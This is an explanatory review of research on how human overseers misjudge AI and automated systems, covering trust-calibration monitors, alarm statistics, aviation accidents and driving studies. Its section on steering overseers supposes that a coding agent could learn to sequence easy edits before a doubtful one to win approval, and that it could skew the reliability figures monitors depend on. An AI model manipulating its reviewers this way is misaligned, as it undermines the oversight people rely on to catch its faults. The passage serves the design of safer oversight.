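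Audits of past work may not settle what the AI will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for patients with different blood pressures. The doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

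Suppose an AI has been choosing between two treatments for a disease and must now choose for new patients under different conditions. Two internal models of the disease would explain all its past choices. Under one, it expects the first treatment to succeed in 20% of the new patients and the second in 80%. Under the other, it expects 80% and 40%. An observer can't tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one option, assuming that the AI is competent and chooses what it expects to work best. An observer is more likely to be able to do so when the new conditions were already common in the old data. If the observer can't rule out any option, an examiner has no firm basis for calling an overseer's prediction mistaken until someone tries the AI in those conditions.

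### When beliefs change during the test

The estimate of 97.7% also assumes that the engineer held the same belief throughout the 20 decisions. Suppose the engineer discovers a run of errors after those decisions, lowers their own estimate of the AI's accuracy to 90%, and reviews all of the next 20 changes. They have now skipped review of 18 of the 40 changes. An analyst who treats this as one stable belief gets an accuracy of 94.7%, which the engineer never believed.

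In *Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction*, Wu, Zhang and Jokinen tried to follow such a change. Ten participants played a warehouse manager who had to identify the contents of boxes with up to four sensors. They lost points for each scan and each wrong decision. Participants had a table showing what different readings implied, but it left out one sensor, a different one for each of two groups. After round 5 of 12, everyone got a complete table.

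The researchers trained simulated players on each of the three tables and compared their choices with the participants'. The method identified the right table more and more often over the first five rounds. When the tables changed, it became less accurate because it started from its earlier conclusion, but it then recovered. An examiner's estimate of what an overseer believes can therefore be out of date, a problem the overseer can also have when the AI changes.

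This was an easy case, because there were only three candidates and the researchers knew when the switch happened. They also treated the table as the participant's mental model, so if a participant misread or ignored it, a correct inference would have counted as an error.

Another approach is to model how people learn. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (II)*, analysed how quickly people pressed a button to identify a picture as a face or a house. A tone before each picture hinted at which it would be, and the reliability of this hint changed every 28 to 40 trials. Reaction times depend on both how strongly a person expects a face and how many errors they would accept to save a second. The researchers estimated the two together, trial by trial.

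The researchers compared two accounts of how participants learned. One assumed that people treat the clue's reliability as fixed, so each new trial affects them less. The other assumed that people expect the reliability to drift, so they gradually discount old trials. Participants knew that the reliability would change, so a sound method should favour the second account. The researchers also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the answer. Similarly, the time an overseer spends reading a change could reveal more than the fact that they reviewed it, although an engineer may read slowly for many reasons besides doubt.

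### Choosing probes and checking the method

An examiner who can run only a few tests should choose those on which the rival explanations disagree. The overconfident engineer would prefer to skip a review until the penalty for a missed error reaches about 44, and the tired engineer until it reaches about 28. Between those values, the overconfident engineer leans towards skipping and the tired one towards reviewing. The examiner would learn almost nothing from tests at 10 or 100, because both engineers would skip nearly every review at 10 and do nearly every review at 100. A prediction test can take even less effort, since the two engineers would give different answers to a question about the agent's accuracy.

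In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024) had participants move one hand to keep an unstable cursor on a screen for six seconds. They could do this by keeping the cursor near the centre or by keeping it still wherever it was. Both strategies can succeed, so the success rate doesn't show which one a person is using. The researchers used simulations to find out which differences between the strategies to look for.

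The researchers simulated a player with each goal and identified which features of the player's movement differed between goals. They then told some people which strategy to use and checked that these features revealed it. They applied the method to monkeys, which can't report their strategy, only after this check.

An examiner could test the review formula in the same way. Some engineers would receive an accurate record of an agent that is right 97.7% of the time and a points scheme in which a review costs 1 point. Others would receive a record showing 92.7% and a scheme in which a review costs 2 points. If the method can't tell from the engineers' choices which group they are in, it won't work for engineers whose beliefs and costs are unknown. Success would be weaker evidence for the method than failure would be against it, because people may apply a figure they have just read more consistently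 than a belief formed over months of work.

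## Trials of monitors that warn users about misplaced reliance

A monitor can warn users without determining what they believe if it judges only whether they chose well. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, built such a monitor and tested it on people inspecting roads with a simulated drone.

### A warning during a storm

At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspected the road image themselves. Okamura and Yamada say that a person over-trusts the drone if they think it is better at the task than they are when it is worse. Nobody can observe this belief, so the monitor treats choosing automation as a sign of it. It flags the choice if manual inspection would succeed more often, and issues a warning if it also flagged at least one of the previous two choices.

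Participants were told that people get about 75% of manual inspections right, and that automatic inspection was very reliable but could vary with the weather. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time for the first six checkpoints, then 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. An on-screen display showed its reliability throughout. One group received no warnings. The other four groups each received a different warning just after a participant chose automatic inspection: a red triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone or the words "This choice might not be a good idea".

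| Warning | Manual checks before the storm | Manual checks during the storm | Inspections right during the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Words | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Manual checks did not rise significantly in the group without warnings, so the reliability display had little effect. During the storm, only the group with the verbal warning checked significantly more than the group without warnings. That group also told damaged roads from sound ones significantly better (a sensitivity, d′, of 0.92 against 0.38).

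Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. However, manual inspections were right 86% of the time during the storm, so checking 22% of roads by hand should give an accuracy of about 58%, and checking 63% should give about 73%. The observed figures are close to these, so the groups may have been too small to show an effect of the warning.

A bigger worry is that 78 of the 194 participants did not finish, because they steered the drone away from the checkpoints and ran out of time. The analysis excludes them, leaving groups of 18 to 29 people. If some warnings distracted people enough to make them lose their way, comparing the groups by only those who finished is not fair.

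The experimenters also gave the monitor information about whether the human or the machine was more reliable at that moment, which is the hardest information to obtain. They had it because they controlled the weather. A monitor for the coding agent would need the same information about each kind of change, and collecting it could take hundreds of careful audits.

Even with that knowledge, the monitor detects a poor choice but not the belief behind it. Okamura and Yamada expected each checkpoint to take 10 seconds to reach, plus 10 seconds for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one. Inspecting all 22 required checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and the limit was 510, so a participant could pick automation to save time while knowing it was worse. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's success rate by a coefficient for how much they want to do the task themselves,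 but someone would have to measure that coefficient first.

The same doubt applies to the improvement, because participants could follow the on-screen warnings without learning that storms impair the drone. The researchers neither asked participants to predict the drone's accuracy nor tested what they did once the warnings stopped, so the 63% is evidence of better choices but only weak evidence of a corrected model.

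The result extends beyond a single fall in reliability. *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) reports that the method also worked when over-reliance and under-reliance alternated, and when people steered a semi-autonomous drone continuously.

### Predicting whether a cue would help

A count of poor choices ignores which tasks they involved. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) point out in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* that someone who has watched an AI fail on one kind of image will expect it to fail on similar ones. Their method, Pred-RC, uses a neural network to predict from a person's history whether they will hand the next task to the AI, both if they see a cue (here, the AI's confidence) and if they don't. It shows the cue only if this would bring the person's predicted reliance sufficiently closer to the AI's chance of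 success.

In one case the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the worker would use the AI after seeing the cue, and a 34.9% chance without it. The cue would reduce the gap between the AI's chance of success and the worker's predicted chance of using it from 50.5 points to 19.7, so Pred-RC showed it, and the worker rightly chose the AI.

The task was to read distorted letters, and the AI read some styles of image much better than others. After training on the choices of 151 workers, the network predicted choices with 81.6% accuracy. Fukuchi and Yamada then tried Pred-RC on 52 new workers, who chose about equally well however few cues they saw, whereas workers who saw cues at random chose worse when they saw fewer. The workers who saw random cues came from the training data and had been recruited earlier, so the comparison was not randomised.

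Pred-RC can also wrongly predict whether someone will use the AI. One worker watched the AI fail three times in a row and took over on the fourth image. For the fifth, the network still predicted a probability of about 96% that the worker would use the AI, with or without the cue. The worker did that image by hand, although the AI would have been right, so the network missed a loss of trust that needed correcting. Fukuchi and Yamada suspect that the network gave too much weight to the image's blue background, which usually led people to choose the AI.

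### Estimating trust from behaviour

Other systems estimate a person's trust over time. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had people work with an image classifier that sometimes asked for help. A neural network estimated their trust from the classifier's accuracy and confidence and from whether they did what it asked. In an experiment with eight people, the network's mean squared error was 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, or a typical error of about two points. Participants could see their previous rating and their average whenever they gave a new rating, which probably kept the ratings steady and easy to predict.

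Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had much less success. They tried five methods of estimating trust from the history of an interaction, including a trained model, and none had an F1 score above 0.5 at finding moments of low or high trust. A monitor gets a score of 0.5 if, for example, it catches half of those moments and half of its alarms are right.

Even a perfect estimate of an overseer's trust in an AI would not show whether that trust was mistaken, because an overseer who rates their trust at 9 out of 10 may be right.

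### Trials with language models

In their main experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason avoided having to estimate people's trust in the assistant by asking them to report it after every question. Doctors who reported high trust accepted 26% of a simulated assistant's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. When they reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

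In one trial, 60 people answered science questions with the help of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. For half of them, the assistant added arguments when their trust was high or low. If trust was above 8 out of 10, it added an argument for another answer, if it had one. If trust was below 5, it added an argument for its own answer. At high trust, over-reliance was 42% in this group and 56% in the other. At low trust, under-reliance was 44% in this group and 65% in the other. Across these high-trust and low-trust cases, final answers were right 68% of the time with the added arguments and 58% without.

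These figures cover only moments of extreme trust. The added arguments could affect who reached such moments later, so the two groups may have differed by then. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which overseers seldom do. The rule responds to high trust whether or not it is warranted, so with a much more accurate assistant it would often produce arguments against correct answers.

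*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) instead compared users' trust with an estimate of the system's reliability. Fifteen people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law while a hidden observer planted flaws and recorded events that should raise or lower confidence in the chatbot. The monitor calculated each person's trust from their ratings and whether they accepted the answers. When trust exceeded estimated reliability by more than a small margin, the monitor told them to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. The trust score did not change on 21 of the 26 occasions when this warning was given on its own.

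Ding and colleagues tried correcting the chatbot's answer six times with people who trusted the chatbot too much, and this narrowed the gap every time. Adding an explanation narrowed it in only one of four attempts. But the narrowing after corrections was partly automatic, because the estimate of the chatbot's reliability rose whenever the observer recorded a correction. The study also had no comparison group.

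A third approach looks for signs of over-reliance in users' behavior, without asking them for ratings. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people whose assistant gave them planted misinformation. In a trip-planning task, people who kept more of the misinformation tended to paste text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute. Those who kept less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. People who read the task closely at the start also tended to over-rely less.

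Liu and colleagues see this as a step towards live detection, but they did not test any warnings. The signs varied between tasks, and some are easy to misread. In a quiz, long pauses before writing to the assistant appeared among nine people with high over-reliance, though such pauses look like careful thought. Heavy pasting is also sensible when the assistant is right, but the one in this study was designed to be wrong. An engineer who accepts long passages of good code would be flagged too.

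### Mismatched expectations within teams

An overseer can also be wrong about what an AI is about to do next. Research on teams has produced monitors for a similar problem, in which two teammates are following different plans without knowing it. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic*, built a coach that infers each teammate's current goal from their movements. It then estimates how well the team will do if both carry on, and how well it would do if both followed the best shared plan. It interrupts if

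expected score with the best plan − expected score with the inferred plans > cost of interrupting + margin

In one task, a person and a robot had to carry heavy boxes together, but each could see only part of the room. The coach interrupted only when the mismatch was predicted to waste more than six time steps, which is the one step an interruption took plus a margin of five. The coach learned how people behave from 160 recorded attempts by 40 earlier participants, who had labelled their own goals as they went.

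In a randomised trial with 30 people in each group, coached teams scored 90.8 on this task and uncoached teams scored 78.6, after subtracting a penalty for the interruptions. The difference is equivalent to about 12 time steps, with an average of 3.9 interruptions. In a flood-rescue task, coached teams saved an average of 6.1 out of seven victims and uncoached teams saved 5.3. However, the coach could see the whole map and told people what to do next, so they may have benefited from that information without noticing that they had misjudged the robot.

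An earlier simulation gives a better idea of how often such a monitor raises false alarms. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) modelled heart operations in which a trainee anaesthetist has to give a drug slowly but may think it should be given all at once. The trainee had the wrong plan in 155 of 300 simulated operations. By the time the surgeon asked for the drug, before any harm was possible, the program had identified 119 of those 155. Overall, it classified 199 of the 300 operations correctly (66.3%), so it must have raised about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the trainee had the right plan.

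### How many alarms would be right

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 overseers have a mistaken model of their AI. A monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so only 47% of its alarms are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of overseers who are mistaken, h is the share of those whom the monitor catches, and f is the share of the others whom it wrongly flags.

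| Monitor | Mistaken (b) | Caught (h) | Wrongly flagged (f) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Mistakes are rarer | 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| False flags are rarer | 10% | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Surgical simulation | 52% | 77% | 45% | 65% |
| Same program, fewer mistakes | 10% | 77% | 45% | 16% |

The last two rows show why a monitor's success rate in a trial may not hold in ordinary work. Experimenters make misplaced reliance common so that they can study it. In the drone task, for example, every choice of automation during the storm counted as a mistake. Mistaken models may be much rarer in ordinary work, and the same monitor's warnings would then be wrong far more often.

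Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. If the monitor in the first row checks everyone weekly and its errors are independent, an overseer with a correct model has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm in ten weeks. Waiting for a second alarm before acting would help if the errors were independent, but often they won't be, because a deadline that makes an engineer skip reviews one week will probably do the same the next.

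Whether 47% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each alarm forces one review that the overseer would have skipped, and the losses are again 1 for a review and 20 for a missed error. If the overseer is mistaken and the agent is right 90% of the time, the review reduces the expected loss by 1. If the overseer is correct and the agent is right 97% of the time, the review increases it by 0.4. The 170 alarms then remove 80 in expected losses and add 36, so the monitor is worth having even though most of its alarms are false. The program in the last row would remove 77 and add 161.

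This calculation assumes that people keep responding to the monitor, which has no benefit once they have learned to ignore it. Seo and colleagues chose the coach's margin carefully because needless interruptions could harm the team's performance and its trust in the coach.

### What to do after an alarm

A warning is the easiest response to misplaced reliance. It worked in the drone task but mostly failed with the chatbot, possibly because the drone warning was about a choice the person had just made and the alternative was one click away, while the chatbot's warning was general and presumably told people what they already knew. One study measured choices, though, and the other used a calculated trust score.

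Reasons for doubting a particular answer give the person more information. Srinivasan and Thomason found that such reasons helped more when shown only while the person's trust was high than when shown every time. With an overconfident assistant, people at high trust who always saw the reasons did worse than people who never saw them.

Showing an overseer an example of the AI failing might correct their mistaken belief about the AI as well as their next choice, but none of these trials responded to an alarm this way. The drone experiment gives some reason for caution. Everyone who chose automatic inspection saw the drone's answer next to the road image for three seconds, and about half of those answers were wrong during the storm, yet the group without warnings kept choosing automation. Overseers may need to be told what kind of failure an example illustrates, such as failures in bad weather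 or in database changes.

A forced check doesn't depend on persuading anyone. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a simpler version, in which people with high trust had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision. The wait reduced over-reliance and improved their answers. But a pause only gives people time, and an engineer who runs the wrong test will miss the fault however long they wait.

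Retraining the overseer is the most expensive response and makes sense only if the overseer's model of the AI is wrong. The robot that taught its operators to steer it improved their commands, but it had an accurate model of its own movement. Companies seldom have such an accurate model of their agents.

Since a monitor detects choices, not the reasons for them, it is sensible to respond to most alarms by first asking the flagged engineer to predict the agent's next changes. An engineer who predicts wrongly needs to see the agent's record, but retraining would not help one who skipped a review because of a deadline. In the example, the examiner would question the 170 flagged people to find the 80 who are mistaken, instead of questioning all 1,000 to find 100.

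### The risk of steering overseers

To decide when a cue will help, a monitor needs to predict how the overseer will react. An AI could use the same predictions to get its work approved. Pred-RC already calculates how much a cue will raise a person's reliance. Fukuchi and Yamada also describe an earlier robot that considered human trust when planning and so did easier tasks first to earn it. That robot was meant to help the team, but a coding agent trained to get its changes accepted could learn to submit several simple, correct edits before a doubtful one.

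Designers may also be tempted to manipulate users. In one experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason showed people with low trust the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't reduce under-reliance. They warn against using models of trust to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

A monitor can also steer users by accident. Ding and colleagues set the chatbot's initial reliability at 0.925, its score on a general knowledge test, so every user appeared to trust it too little at the start of a session. The monitor's standard message for that case was that the system performs well in general and that people can rely on it, so new users qualified for this reassurance before the chatbot had done any work for them.

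One reply is to run the monitor separately from the AI it watches. Okamura's dissertation distinguishes the AI that does the task from a "trust calibration AI", and the coach built by Seo and colleagues doesn't carry boxes. A separate monitor has no work of its own to get approved, but separation achieves little if the monitor still depends on the supervised AI for information, as it may. In the Pred-RC case above, the AI's reported chance of success was 85.4%, and the cue was expected to raise reliance from 34.9% to 65.7%. If the true chance had been 40%, the cue would have widened the gap between reliance and the true chance of success from 5 percentage points to 26. A separate monitor that relied on the AI's figure would still have shown the cue. The reliability estimates therefore have to come from audits that the supervised AI can't influence.

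A stricter safeguard is to let the monitor recommend checking the agent's work but never recommend relying on it. This would prevent reassurance like the chatbot's, but it would not help overseers such as the doctors who rejected most of the correct diagnoses when their trust was low. The monitor could also still influence overseers by withholding warnings. An examiner could test for this by planting faults in the agent's work, as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans, and counting how often an overseer approves faulty work without a warning from the monitor.

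## Accident reports and driving studies: mistaken models of automation in use

In the trials of monitors, people used an unfamiliar system for a short time, and little depended on their choices. Pilots and drivers have supervised automation for decades with much more at stake. After a flight accident, investigators can compare what the pilots say they expected with a second-by-second record of what the aircraft did.

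### The right action in the wrong mode

An automation surprise happens when an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects. One common cause is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds to commands, so a confused operator can take an action that would be correct in a different mode.

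Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, analysed a case from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft neared that altitude, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain changed the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, so the aircraft kept climbing, whereas a few seconds earlier it would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," before levelling off about 500 feet too high.

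In fact the autopilot had armed. The captain noticed the unexpected behavior but explained it wrongly. A pilot who believed that explanation might check the arming more carefully next time and still make the same mistake.

### What the Asiana pilot expected

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying the Boeing 777 was an experienced captain but had only flown this type with instructors for 33.5 hours. The aircraft had an autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers to control speed or climb.

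The aircraft was too high, so the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. He had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet in case he had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so the automation began a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into "hold", a mode in which it does not move the levers. The cockpit displays showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed it. The engines idled for 70 seconds, and the speed fell from 169 knots to 103, far below the selected 137.

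The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) interviewed the pilot afterwards. According to passages of its report that Albright reproduces, he thought the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed while it was on. He expected it to take over again if he moved the levers himself and then let go. He also expected it to add power if the aircraft became too slow, as a protection on the Airbus A320 he had flown before would. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes his unintended shutdown of automatic speed control to a "faulty mental model".

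The 777 did have a low-speed feature of this kind, but it did not work in hold mode. The NTSB investigator Cox writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the feature triggers at 8 knots below the reference landing speed, or 124 knots on this flight. The aircraft slowed through 124 knots about 20 seconds before impact. Later tests indicated that the crew could probably have avoided the seawall by abandoning the landing as late as 11 seconds before impact. If the feature had worked as the pilot expected, it would probably have added power in time.

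His mistaken model probably also affected where he looked. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a talk in which Cox and his colleague William Bramble said that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. Bramble explained that the crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed, and that people's expectations guide where they look. Attention and beliefs are therefore harder to separate than in the example of the engineer who scrolled past a faulty line. An engineer may skim a database change because she thinks the agent has already tested it, and an examiner could wrongly attribute the skimming to tiredness.

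### Signs before the crash

A test pilot from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had already run into the same exception in 2010, and was alarmed when a Boeing 787's autothrottle did not maintain speed in hold mode. The pilot had flown the 777, which used essentially the same logic, for 500 hours. Aviation Week's *FAA 'Strongly Encouraged' Autothrottle Change* reports that the FAA urged Boeing in 2011 to make the 787's low-speed feature work in every mode.

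Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member, wrote that Boeing added clearer guidance to the 787 manuals but did nothing for the 777. However, a simulator instructor told investigators he had learned of the exception from a 2012 update to the 777 manual.

A ground instructor at Asiana had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed on three occasions. He called it an "anomaly" and warned his students, including the pilot of flight 214, but the airline did not change its manuals or ask Boeing about it. The pilot therefore still held a mistaken belief about the autothrottle after being correctly informed at least once.

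After the crash, investigators described the pilot's sequence of actions to four Asiana captains who taught on the 777 and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly said it would go into hold and stay there, one thought it would move the levers forward again, and one did not know. This is the kind of prediction test described earlier, and the airline could have given it to its pilots before the accident. Asking pilots how confident they were might also have helped, since the pilot flying told investigators he was not confident in his understanding of the system.

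### A new function that pilots did not know about

Unlike the Asiana pilot, who misunderstood a feature he knew about, pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had no expectations about its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because nobody had told them it existed. MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. According to Fortune (2020), Boeing designed it to make the MAX feel like the previous generation of 737s.

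A faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames technical design flaws, management failures and wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the rules.

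Boeing had a reason to keep the description of MCAS short. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes a company email warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might increase "certification and training impact". In 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at low speeds as well. House investigators, quoted by AirInsight, said that Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual hours after the redesign was approved, and that the FAA agreed. PBS reported that Indonesian investigators found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or crew training.

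Boeing did not tell pilots moving from the older 737 to the 737 MAX about MCAS. Their mental model was right for the earlier aircraft, and ordinary flights gave them little reason to revise it, because Boeing had built MCAS to make the two aircraft feel alike. A provider could leave overseers in a similar position by updating a coding agent without telling them while keeping its tone and report format the same.

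Boeing's designers also had to predict how quickly pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, because the safety case relied on pilots as a check. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, describes similar problems on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The crew did not record the defect fully, and maintenance staff did not fix it. As at Asiana, someone had already encountered the problem, but the people who needed to know about it did not get a useful account.

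Missing information explains less about the second crash, because between the two accidents Boeing sent airlines a message about MCAS and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Pilots who know that a function exists may still be unable to recognise and stop it within seconds. Boeing later changed the function as well as the manuals and training. MCAS now activates only if two sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can also override it with the control column.

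### What investigators can reconstruct

The Asiana investigation gives a better account than most of the experiments of how a mistaken model does harm. The flight recorder shows when the pilot changed each setting, and the interviews connect those actions to a specific false belief. But an accident report can't show how common the belief is, because investigators don't interview the pilots who hold it and land safely. The NTSB noted that crews continue about 97% of unstable approaches to a landing, so a risky decision usually doesn't lead to an accident investigation.

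Sumwalt was convinced that misunderstandings of the autothrottle were fairly common, but his evidence was a handful of cases and the opinion of one airline's head of 777 training. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of the automation until they had flown regular flights for about three months. That is closer to a measure of how common misunderstandings are, although a pilot can feel comfortable with a mistaken understanding.

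Interviews after a crash are also poor evidence of what people believed before it. One Asiana captain who knew about the exception said he had learned of it only after the accident. People can also misremember what happened. Two of the pilots on flight 214 said the instructor had briefly switched off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering. This would have returned the autothrottle to speed control, but the recorded data showed that he had switched off only one.

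In its submission, Asiana emphasised the autothrottle's design, while Boeing, according to AIN (2014), cited "numerous cues" that should have alerted the crew. These explanations are compatible, and the NTSB's list of causes and contributing factors includes the complex automation, poor speed monitoring, inadequate training and fatigue. A pilot might have avoided the crash by having a correct model of the automation, or by checking the speed sooner despite the false belief.

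### Drivers learn the limits they meet

Researchers can avoid hindsight by asking people about a system before anything goes wrong and then following them as they use it. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, did this with a system that controls a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. They gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the system. One was accurate, one left out all the system's problems, and one included problems it did not have. The participants then all drove with the same system in a simulator three times within six weeks.

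With experience, the models of all three groups became more alike and more accurate. Drivers learned about limitations missing from their description by running into them, and problems that never occurred tended to drop out of their models. A thesis on this research, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that the idealised description raised trust and acceptance at first, but that both then fell steadily as drivers met limitations they had not expected.

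Real limitations can fade from a driver's mental model, just as invented ones can. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 people who drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers did most of their learning in the first five drives, or about three and a half hours. But limitations they had been told about and did not encounter tended to disappear from their mental models. That may be what happened to the Asiana pilot, who had heard about the exception in a classroom and apparently never experienced it. The study also suggests that repeated use will correct an engineer's beliefs about an agent's common failures but do little to correct beliefs about rare ones.

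These beliefs can matter more than trust when a system fails. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' models of the system affected how they reacted to a failure, but their trust in it did not. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. Still, the result is a reason to ask overseers what they expect the AI to do rather than how much they trust it.

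The cruise control in the studies by Beggiato and colleagues stayed the same throughout, but manufacturers now update the software in cars already on the road. The studies show how drivers learn a stable system but did not test how quickly they notice changes to a familiar one. The students whose automated adviser changed without warning were slow to adjust even with constant feedback, and a driver may go months without encountering the situation that an update affects.

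### Comparing two state machines

An analyst can look for some of these mismatches before anyone uses the system. In Rushby's method, the analyst describes the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it between them. The analyst then uses training material or expert advice to describe, in the same form, how a typical operator would expect the machine to behave. A program called a model checker goes through every possible sequence of events and reports any where the two descriptions conflict.

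A simplified 777 autothrottle has three states: speed, thrust and hold. Selecting flight level change moves it from speed to thrust. When the pilot pulls the levers back and lets go, the autothrottle stays in speed if it was in speed, but switches to hold if it was in thrust. It can move the levers in speed and thrust but not in hold. The pilot's presumed model has only one state, "on", in which the autothrottle can always move the levers.

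Starting from speed, no single action produces a disagreement. With two actions there are four possible sequences:

| First action | Second action | Actual state | Can it move the levers? | Pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull levers back | Pull levers back | Speed | Yes | Yes |
| Pull levers back | Select flight level change | Thrust | Yes | Yes |
| Select flight level change | Select flight level change | Thrust | Yes | Yes |
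| Select flight level change | Pull levers back | Hold | No | Yes |

Only the last sequence exposes the mistake, and the Asiana pilot followed that sequence. A test pilot who tried each action separately would have missed the mistake. The number of sequences doubles with every extra action, but the program only has to check each combination of machine state and operator state once. There are only three combinations here, so it can cover sequences of any length almost instantly.

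Rushby applied the method to the autopilot that had surprised the captain at 5,000 feet, and the program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds. He then tested a repair that two other researchers had proposed. It removed the original problem but created a new one, in which a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button would wrongly believe the autopilot was still armed to level off at the selected altitude. Correcting that exposed a third mismatch, and after another change the program found none. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so these results demonstrate the method but are not findings about the aircraft.

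The method can also test whether a display would help. Rushby added an operator who sometimes misremembers whether the autopilot is armed, and the program found many errors. The errors in the operator's actions disappeared once he added a light showing the true setting and assumed that the operator checked it before every action. That is a demanding assumption, since the Asiana crew had a display of the mode and did not notice it.

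The program finds places where a typical operator would go wrong, but it can't show whether an individual operator's model is mistaken. It would report the same sequence for an airline whose pilots all knew about the exception. Rushby says he is looking for error-prone designs and does not need to examine any particular operator's model.

The method also needs a manageable list of states. An analyst can write down when a coding agent asks for permission, but not every condition under which it will write a faulty database change. For permissions, one of Rushby's suggestions would suit AI updates well. He proposes checking a pilot's model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against the behaviour of another, such as the A340, to learn what to emphasise in retraining. A provider could similarly treat the old version of an agent as the engineer's presumed model and compare it with the new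 version.

Suppose the old version always asked before deleting a file, while the new one asks only until the engineer has approved one deletion. The shortest sequence that distinguishes the two is an approved deletion followed by a second deletion. An examiner can describe that situation to the engineer and ask what the agent will do next. If the engineer says it will ask permission again, they still have a model of the old version.

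## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An engineer may correctly predict what a new version of an agent will do before it deletes a file, yet still approve the deletion without reading the prompt. So researchers have to watch people supervise agents as well as ask them what they expect. In 2026, several groups ran experiments in which they watched people do this. They measured what participants checked, what they caught and how sure they felt, but didn't ask them beforehand where the AI would go wrong. The results are therefore good evidence about failures of oversight, but only indirect evidence about overseers' mistaken models of the AI.

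### Feeling careful, checking and catching the error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a defect that the checks missed. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed the checks. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

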